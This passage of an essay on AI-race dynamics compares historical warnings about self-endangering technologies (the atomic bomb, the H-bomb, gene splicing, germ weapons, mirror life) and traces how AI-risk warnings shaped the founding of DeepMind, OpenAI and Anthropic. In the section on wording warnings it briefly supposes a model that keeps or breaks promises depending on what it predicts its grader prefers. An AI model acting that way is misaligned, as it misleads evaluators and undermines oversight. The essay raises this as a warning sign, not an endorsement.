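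In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) trace the habit to the history of the idea of security. From about 1940, especially in the United States, institutions of "national security" replaced ministries of war, and people learned to talk about security in terms of us and them. They doubt that anyone can replace the nation with humanity and keep the rest of the language unchanged. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) adds that strategic rivalry makes audiences more willing to accept an issue as a matter of security. People who use a chatbot every day may resist the idea that it threatens the nation, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence that could make them doubt an alarming description of it.

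Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, built a theory around this problem in his 2023 doctoral dissertation. No world authority can speak for humanity or act on its behalf, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree that humanity is in danger. Each of them hears two competing stories. In one, the technology threatens everybody and calls for common restraint. In the other, a foreign power threatens the nation, which must therefore be strong. Sears names three variables that help decide which story wins:

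- **How stable the distribution of power is.** States that expect the balance to shift worry more about their relative position. A warning that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage tells them to expect just that.
- **Who has influence at home, and what they want.** Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from the technology industry, which would benefit from a competitive policy.
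- **What leaders believe about threats.** A leader who already sees the rival as the main danger will find the national story easier to accept.

When these conditions favour the national story, fear of the other side outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears applied the theory to atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970 and AI since 2014.

Putting one's own nation first is a choice about values, not a factual error. It is also not enough to cause a race, though Sears's contrast between the two stories tends to hide this. Even the purely selfish countries in the illustrative game prefer mutual restraint when the risk is high. Officials go wrong when they concentrate so hard on the rival that they forget the danger from their own system. A patriotic official who kept that danger in mind too would still want an agreement.

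In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall extends Sears's argument and asks how a dangerous technology arrives and why it stays. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time more people accepted the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily give it up.

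Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make one far worse if it came. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a leader with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4 per cent, while the risk over a century is about 63 per cent. So each government enjoys the benefits and leaves most of the danger to its successors.

Rendall thinks the same may happen with AI if alignment needs constant work on each new system, contrary to the common assumption that the danger will pass once somebody aligns the first superintelligence. The risk in any one year could then look small enough to accept, and every government could find a reason to continue a little longer. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find a related habit among policymakers, who tended to "eternalize" global threats in debates about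 atomic energy and the climate. If Rendall is right, a warning is most likely to succeed before armies and economies depend on the technology.

A sceptic can object that material interests, not speech, decide whether countries race. In a prisoner's dilemma, they race whatever anyone calls the threat, and governments often give speeches about national survival to justify what they have already decided to do. The theory is also hard to test, because a scholar who identifies the winning story by looking at whether states raced can't then use that story to explain the race. Sears partly concedes the point about material interests by including the distribution of power among his variables.

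The objection is convincing when a country's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. It is weaker in a trust dilemma, where speeches can change what each country expects of the other. A president who announces that the nation must win gives the rival a good reason to doubt that restraint is possible, even if neither country's interests have changed.

Karnofsky suggests a psychological reason for the national story's advantage. He contrasts a "caution" frame, in which the main danger is that people develop advanced AI too hastily, with a "competition" frame, in which the main question is who gets it first. People using the two frames often favour opposite actions, such as slowing AI research versus speeding up one country's laboratories.

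He expected too many people to choose competition, mostly because helping good people beat bad ones is more exciting than helping everyone avoid an impersonal disaster. Competition also offers lucrative work, and falling behind a frightening rival is easier to imagine than misaligned AI. These were expectations rather than findings, and he gave serious weight to both frames. Still, they fit the other routes well, since each route ends with something an ambitious person might enjoy doing.

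### Wording the warning and choosing the messenger

Anyone warning about the technology should say more about why control might fail than about what the winner would gain, so that people don't believe only the part about the gains. Exaggerating the gains can make a warning fail even when people believe all of it. If officials value winning at 150, racing alone with an even chance of catastrophe is worth 75 to them, more than the 70 they would get from mutual restraint. AI companies are poorly placed to give the warning because investors may take the part about power as advertising. A researcher who can demonstrate a failure of control, such as a model that keeps or breaks its promises depending on what it predicts its grader prefers, gives people something more definite to worry about.

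When a warning focuses on how reckless one country is, listeners can easily conclude that another country should take the lead. That conclusion is harder to draw from a warning about what no developer can yet do, including those on the speaker's own side. Gan's results also suggest that the speaker should ask for a rule that binds everyone, since one lab's restraint has so little effect. The head of a leading lab will struggle to deliver this message, because listeners will notice that the lab is still building the technology.

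Rivals will find a warning easier to trust if it includes the reassuring results along with the alarming ones, and if their own scientists can repeat the tests. Chinese officials, for example, have less reason to suspect a Chinese researcher than a foreign one of wanting China to fall behind. A lab can also make its warning more believable by making a sacrifice, such as stopping some of its own work first.

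Keeping the focus on protecting humanity probably requires speakers from several countries and an audience beyond defence ministries. Hobson and Corry warn that a powerful state can pass off its own interests as those of humanity, so a warning on humanity's behalf from a single government may only bring the distrust back. Yet leaving out national security also has a drawback, because governments are used to discussing emergencies in those terms. Evidence raises a similar problem. The leading labs are often the first to see a new danger, but the tests that reveal it also show how capable their systems are, and rivals have more reason to doubt these labs than to doubt anyone else.

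## Earlier warnings that a technology endangered its own makers

Since 1942, scientists have repeatedly warned that a technology could ruin the people who built it. If people's response to a danger depends on its source, the builders in these cases would be expected to have held back, whatever their rivals were doing. Seven well-known warnings allow a rough test of this idea. Some concerned a danger that would have remained even without a rival. Others were written as warnings of a threat to all mankind, but the harm could come only through a war.

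### A fire in the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer and a few other physicists met at Berkeley to work out how to make an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, each fusion might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. The Americans could have caused this themselves with their first test.

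Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, that a nuclear weapon might set the planet on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Hans Bethe meanwhile did the calculations and found a runaway fire extremely unlikely.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. A fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from radiation given off by hot electrons, which escapes through the transparent air without heating it. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6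 at around 100 billion degrees, where the margin was narrowest. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and with a far larger bomb, a further kind of radiation loss would have put the fire out. Inside Science quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ended more cautiously, concluding that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first atomic test had taken place a year earlier. The night before that test, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues bets on whether the air would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's overseers, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that it had. Weapons physicists could also be badly wrong, as in 1954, when they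 expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini to yield about 6 megatons and it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel.

The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had worked with such odds. The calculation took little effort, and the project continued in the meantime. Because the result was reassuring, nobody had to choose between building the bomb and protecting the atmosphere. People who believed they were racing Hitler were willing to check a danger to themselves, but nobody can say whether they would have given up the bomb if the result had been alarming.

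### Bohr, Franck and the failure of international control

Other scientists worried about what would happen if the bomb worked as planned. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had escaped the German occupation, wrote to Roosevelt in July 1944 that without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He wanted the Allies to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, while an offer could still build trust. Churchill gave him a hostile hearing. That September, Churchill and Roosevelt considered using the bomb against Japan and, in the same note, called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

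In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilárd, sent the War Department a report arguing that the United States could not keep the basic science secret and that other countries would catch up within years. They warned that the United States would then be especially exposed because its people and industry were packed into large cities. They also expected a surprise attack on Japan to start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control the bomb, so they proposed first demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island.

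R. Gordon Arneson, who had been secretary to the committee advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the report had raised the question of how to use the bomb. He said the committee had concluded, as Stimson had, that it should be used against Japan at the first opportunity.

Bohr and Franck warned Americans that their own bomb would make them less safe because other countries would build bombs in reply. An American bomb in storage would not hurt anyone by itself, and the danger would have disappeared if those countries had decided not to build their own. So an official could accept everything in the Franck report and still want to keep the bomb until the Soviet Union had signed an agreement.

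In January 1946 the United States, the Soviet Union and four other countries resolved that the United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) points out that this effort was already late, since the weapon existed and many countries did not want to renounce it. Under the American plan, which Bernard Baruch presented that June, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first.

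Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the Soviet proposal did not provide for inspections, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure nobody else could arm. His Secretary of State had already joked to the Soviet foreign minister about pulling an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Stalin was building a bomb, and better drafting probably would not have stopped him.

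### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, then reviewed its work and asked whether to develop a "Super" bomb. In a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told the president that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

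The commission had first asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met under Oppenheimer for two days in October, with Conant and Fermi among the eight members present. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the weapon's power was the difficulty of delivering it. The members gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but none would endorse it.

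Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that nobody should ever produce the weapon. They feared that the radioactivity from even a few very large explosions might have global effects. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon's existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

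The committee was not pacifist, since it asked in the same report for more atomic bombs and for smaller ones that armies could use on the battlefield. The majority also addressed the argument that the Russians might build the Super. It wrote that American work on the weapon would not deter them, and that if they used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Frisch and Peierls had argued in 1940 that the best protection against a bomb was a similar bomb. By the majority's reasoning, the atomic bombs the United States already had were similar enough.

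The committee's warning went further than Franck's, since the six members opposed the Super even if the Russians went ahead. But the harm they described still depended on someone deciding to use the weapon. The technical doubts also couldn't be settled by calculation, as Bethe had settled the question about the atmosphere. The committee found no experiment "short of actual test" that would add much to its confidence that a design would work, so finding out whether the Super was possible meant building it.

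The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they were sure that the Soviets would pursue the weapon and argued that the United States should build it first. Truman met his three advisers on the question on 31 January 1950. A history published by Oxford University Press says that he had already decided, that he asked "What the hell are we waiting for?" and that the meeting lasted seven minutes. In a more famous version, Arneson, by then a State Department official, wrote in 1969 that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said there was no choice. Like Sachs's story about Roosevelt, this account was published long after the event and is suspiciously neat.

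If Truman did ask that question, the committee's case did not depend on the answer. The committee had acknowledged that the Russians might succeed, and had argued that an American Super would not help if they did. In public, Truman spoke of defending the country against any possible aggressor, and said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). According to the New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

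The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear one in August 1953 and a full one in November 1955. If the Americans had waited, they would have detected the 1953 explosion and could have started then, with much faster computers than they had in 1950. So the committee's advice was probably less risky than the Joint Chiefs believed. But the committee's hope of setting an example looks naive. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness.

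### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would enable bacteria to make toxins or resist antibiotics when they did not naturally do so, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria could copy.

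The first victim of an accident would probably have been the person doing the experiment. The argument for the pause did not involve a hostile state, although laboratories competed hard with one another. The pause was short and seems to have held. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed cabinets, filtered air or bacteria weakened so that they could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs, would stay off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules in 1976.

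Biologists then tested whether the fear was justified. In work published in 1979, an NIH team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never caught the virus from the bacteria, although the virus on its own infects mice easily. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years.

Scientists gave up very little by pausing recombinant DNA research, because the pause delayed its benefits by only months. Those benefits were large, as the first company founded on the method showed in 1978 when it got bacteria to make human insulin. A sceptic could add that most of the people at Asilomar wanted to do the research, and that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

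### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on germs to defence. He described the weapons' consequences as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable" and warned of global epidemics. A contagious germ may spread back to the country that released it, so such weapons could also endanger their makers. But the American arsenal relied mostly on agents such as anthrax, which rarely spread from person to person, so it threatened the United States less than Nixon's words suggested.

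The United States also had little need of germ weapons. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against America, "we'll nuke 'em". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons could give smaller countries a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, and that America had every reason to discourage such weapons. Renouncing them was therefore in the national interest even if they posed no danger to American laboratories or troops.

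In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people in and around the city. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin admitted the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to America that year, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

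### Nuclear winter

By the early 1980s both superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and strategists worried that one side might try to destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear Winter* in *Science*. They used computer models to track smoke from burning cities and dust from ground explosions. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, only a few per cent of normal sunlight reached the ground and inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons might have similar effects if the bombs fell on large cities.

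Sagan drew out the implication for strategy in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, arguing that a large first strike might ruin the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Neither Franck nor the General Advisory Committee had claimed that a successful attack would be dangerous to the attacker. A country could still safely own the weapons as long as nobody set them off, so the argument counted against attacking and against keeping an enormous arsenal, but not against keeping a small one as a deterrent.

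Models of nuclear winter were disputed from the start. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in 1986 that a more realistic model, which included the warmth of the oceans, gave much milder cooling. After the Iraqi army set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Carl Sagan warned of effects on the climate well beyond the Gulf, but the smoke stayed low and the cooling was mostly local. Later models, from 2007 onwards, again predicted severe and lasting cooling. Their results depend on how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise, and nobody has been able to measure either in a real nuclear war.

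In 1985 the American Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, reported to Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for the existing policies of deterrence, new weapons and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev later called the nuclear winter findings a great stimulus to act, and the two arsenals began to shrink in the late 1980s. But the Soviet economy was in trouble and relations were improving at the same time, so his recollection is weak evidence that the findings caused the cuts.

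### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and its proteins are made of left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution could never reverse them all at once, but scientists might one day do so in a laboratory.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to create such an organism, and most had at first doubted that it was a serious danger. They changed their minds because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria could enter the body through the same small wounds as ordinary ones and then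 multiply almost unopposed. The viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would not starve either, because some common bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, and engineers could add the ability to consume ordinary sugar.

Mirror bacteria could spread among people, animals and plants, regardless of who had made them. Adamala and colleagues also rejected the remedy that scientists had accepted at Asilomar. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria that depended on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might undo the safeguard, and somebody else could remove it on purpose. Countermeasures such as mirror antibiotics could not protect whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling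 evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary, and they asked funders not to support the work.

Mirror bacteria would offer little benefit. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can already produce them without the bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and existed before the world began to discuss controls. They estimate that mirror bacteria are at least ten years away, though $500 million to $1 billion and a concerted effort might shorten that.

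*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that, before the warning about mirror life, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related research. Those projects have since shrunk or ended, and several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, but the major scientific bodies had not adopted one by February 2026. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, who wants researchers, as a first step, to stop any work that would lead directly to a mirror organism. Further limits are harder to set. A mirror version of the ribosome, which builds proteins, would make drugs easier to manufacture but would also be a large step towards a mirror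 cell. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but he could accept it if it never went into a living organism or synthetic cell.

The evidence on mirror bacteria has gaps. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but it is less certain that they could evade the immune system, partly because the sugars the immune system uses to recognise invaders already vary in handedness among species. Fady's centre has drawn up experiments that could test these questions without bringing anyone closer to a mirror cell. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a meeting where organisers polled 125 participants, many of them biosafety specialists, and found considerable uncertainty about how risky creating mirror life would be.

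In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026), Ireland knew of no group trying to make a mirror organism, but reported fears that a terrorist, a rogue state or just a curious scientist might eventually do it. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that more people will be able to try as the parts become cheaper, and recommends agreeing on limits well before anyone can make a cell that copies itself. Policy discussion was still at an early stage in November, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026). The restraint so far is real, but nobody has yet had to give up a mirror bacterium that they knew how to build.

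### Comparing the cases

| Warning | Danger without any rival? | Prize | Rival in view? | Could anyone check safely? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, 1942 | Yes | Very large | Germany | Yes, by calculation | Work continued and the check was reassuring |
| Bohr and Franck, 1944–45 | No | Very large | Soviet Union | No | Use of the bomb, then failed talks |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Only if someone used it | Large | Soviet Union | No | A crash programme |
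| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Large | Other laboratories | Yes, in stages | A short pause, then rules |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Partly | Small for a nuclear power | Soviet Union | Partly | American renunciation, Soviet expansion |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Only if someone attacked | Large | The other superpower | Only in models | No clear effect |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | Small | None known | In part | No known attempt to build it |

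The source of the danger seems to matter. In the three cases where a technology could have harmed its makers without a rival or a decision to attack, the people doing the work either investigated the danger or waited. They did so even in 1942, when they believed Germany was ahead. Where the harm would come through war, governments mostly kept the weapon or built a bigger one. Defenders of the contrast between the two warnings would expect this pattern.

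How much people stood to gain could also explain this pattern. Restraint has lasted only in the American renunciation of germ weapons and, so far, with mirror life, and in both cases the people holding back thought they were giving up little. The pause in recombinant DNA research ended as soon as scientists believed they could get its benefits while taking precautions. Nobody gave up anything over the fear of igniting the atmosphere.

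Biological weapons offer the best comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union faced the same germs and signed the same treaty, yet the United States ended its weapons program while the Soviet Union expanded its own. The danger of the germs themselves cannot explain this difference. The two governments' beliefs about each other may explain part of it. Alibek and his colleagues in the Soviet program assumed the Americans were cheating, while Nixon thought he could do without germ weapons whatever the Soviets did.

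Like the General Advisory Committee, Nixon reasoned that America could answer a terrible new weapon with the nuclear weapons it already had. Truman had rejected the committee's argument five months after the Soviet atomic test, when the balance of power was shifting in the way that Sears thought would favour the national story. Nixon accepted a similar argument when few people in his government regarded germ weapons as decisive. The expected military advantage and the timing differed more between the two cases than the source of the danger did.

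Where people in these cases could check a danger safely, the results made them comfortable continuing with the technology. Bethe's calculations let those on the bomb project carry on with a clear conscience, and the polyoma experiment helped to loosen the rules on gene splicing. Those outcomes were appropriate if the fears were mistaken. The immune-system experiments that Fady wants could have the same effect on mirror life, or could turn a tentative agreement into a firm one. Without a safe check, whoever can point to a more familiar danger tends to win the argument. Truman's advisers could not say whether the Super would work, but they all knew that the Russians had just tested an atomic bomb.

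Seven cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Three yes-or-no factors alone make eight combinations, and most of the answers in the table are matters of degree. The cases are also not independent, since Fermi, Conant and Oppenheimer were involved in both the atmosphere question and the advice on the Super, and campaigners against mirror life have consciously borrowed from Asilomar. All seven cases are famous, and a warning that led people to drop an idea quietly would leave little record. A selection with more industrial chemicals and fewer bombs might have suggested a different pattern.

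The sample also lacks the most informative case, one in which a careful check confirmed that a technology promising very large rewards would destroy its makers even in peacetime, while a rival was close to building it. The closest was the question of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which would have qualified if Bethe's calculations had shown that it would.

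## What the founders of AI companies did with the warnings

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had no calculation like Bethe's to reassure them about the danger of AI. Several of them believed that superintelligence might escape human control, and they started companies to build it anyway. They explained why in emails, essays and court testimony. The rival they feared was usually another company, but sometimes it was China.

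### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, which most investors then considered science fiction. According to Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, a venture capitalist who also supported Yudkowsky's own institute. Thiel invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded that AI might end humanity. Legg himself called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

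DeepMind had no obvious rival in 2010, so its founders can't have been trying to beat anyone in particular. Hassabis had been interested in AI since he was a teenager designing computer games, so the warning doesn't explain his ambition, though it helps explain where some of DeepMind's money came from. DeepMind became a rival for others to fear when Google bought it in January 2014.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

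In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk, who had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, in which Altman said it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

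Einstein had asked Roosevelt for little more than ore and better-funded experiments, while Altman asked for the Manhattan Project by name. Altman's case depended on the claim, which he made in two sentences, that nobody could stop AI, because accepting it leaves only the question of who should build it.

In June Altman suggested a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been planning a letter about regulation, which Altman advised releasing once the new laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *The Verge*'s *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists this exchange as the trial's Exhibit No. 5.

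Musk gave the jury a more personal explanation in April 2026. He traced OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who, according to Fortune (2026), had called him a "specieist". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that Page objected to Musk putting humanity's survival above AI's. Musk added that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. PBS's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the founders' motives. Musk's emails from the time leave little doubt that Google frightened him, and they are better evidence than a litigant's memory of a quarrel more than ten years earlier.

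In February 2016 Elon Musk told Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI's power. Like the earlier warnings that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, these were fears about a rival, in this case Google.

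Spreading AI widely would do little about misalignment, since many copies of a system that nobody can control are no safer than one. A correspondent put a version of this objection to Musk in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of computers. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that until then sharing its work was good for recruitment.

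Musk's testimony suggests how fear of the technology and fear of a rival came together. He compared a superintelligence to a very clever child that a parent can't control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. On this view it matters a great deal who the parent is, so fear of the machine leads to fear of the person who might build it, in Musk's case Larry Page.

In July 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a memo, which OpenAI (2024) later released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 of the graphics chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600 and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. His requirements for building safe AGI included having the best results in the field every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Gregory points out that Musk received the memo less than a week before he told a meeting of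 American governors that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and asked them to regulate it.

China came up in the correspondence nine days after the memo, when Musk forwarded an article about its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a plan in which OpenAI would become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. But the founders had been worrying about Google for two years and were already discussing such a change, and China was an additional reason for it.

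The founders soon began to fear one another. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an AI dictatorship, and that giving Musk the power to create one would therefore be a bad idea. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, and signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

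### Anthropic and its "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, told an interviewer in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that making them bigger would not be enough to make them safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the plan as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would develop safety methods that others could copy and show that responsible practices were possible, so that other companies would have to match them to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

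Anthropic hoped to change rival AI companies, and its founders knew OpenAI best. Amodei insists that the plan does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, so it differs from the argument that careful developers should stay ahead. The difference is smaller in practice. He admits that the plan works better for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He also rejects stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

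He had faced the same trade-off at OpenAI. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that he argued for building bigger language models as fast as possible but delaying their release, to give OpenAI more time in the lead. His team then used 10,000 chips to train GPT-3, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. When OpenAI began to offer access to GPT-3 in 2020, the model stirred up interest in large models among rivals, including Google, Facebook and several Chinese companies.

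### Would the companies have existed anyway?

Altman wrote in a 2023 post that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was barely respectable, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's emails to Musk in May and June 2015 do not mention Yudkowsky, so the last claim is hard to check.

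The case that the warnings recruited funders is fairly strong. Musk promised to cover any part of OpenAI's first $1 billion that other donors did not provide. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. The warnings may have recruited researchers too. Brockman noted in 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, a member of OpenAI's founding team, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and some stock. Altman thought they were all there for the mission, though the mission also included openness and the chance to work with some of the best people in the field.

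Facebook's offer also supports the other side. Large companies were paying huge sums for AI researchers without any encouragement from Yudkowsky, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI. Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Sutskever argued in his memo that the basic ideas about neural networks had been right and had lacked only fast enough computers. If so, somebody would have made the breakthroughs once the hardware was good enough.

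Hao disputes this. She found that neither Google nor Chinese investors put very large sums into bigger language models until ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that people wanted them, even though Google already had what it needed to build them. So OpenAI probably brought the race forward, perhaps by a few years, though how many is guesswork.

Better evidence would help to separate the two accounts:

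- DeepMind's failed pitches from 2010 and 2011 would show whether ordinary investors would have replaced Thiel and Tallinn.
- Early employees could say which jobs they turned down. A researcher who would have done the same work at Google added little to the race by joining OpenAI.
- Google's internal plans for 2018 to 2022 might show when it meant to train a model as large as GPT-3.
- Laboratories whose leaders dismissed the danger, such as Facebook's, offer a comparison, but only for results they reached before they had OpenAI's to copy.

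On present evidence, the warnings had a large influence on who founded and funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and a smaller one on DeepMind. They probably affected the timing of the race, but it is much less likely that the race depended on them. Their influence must have shrunk as the companies raised more money. Tallinn's $124 million mattered to a new company, but Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, mostly from people who had presumably never read Yudkowsky.

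It is also unclear which part of the warning drew people into founding AI companies. Musk and Altman fully accepted that AI was dangerous. They also believed that someone would build it regardless, and that belief had more to do with founding OpenAI than any claim about misalignment.

### Employees ask for a brake
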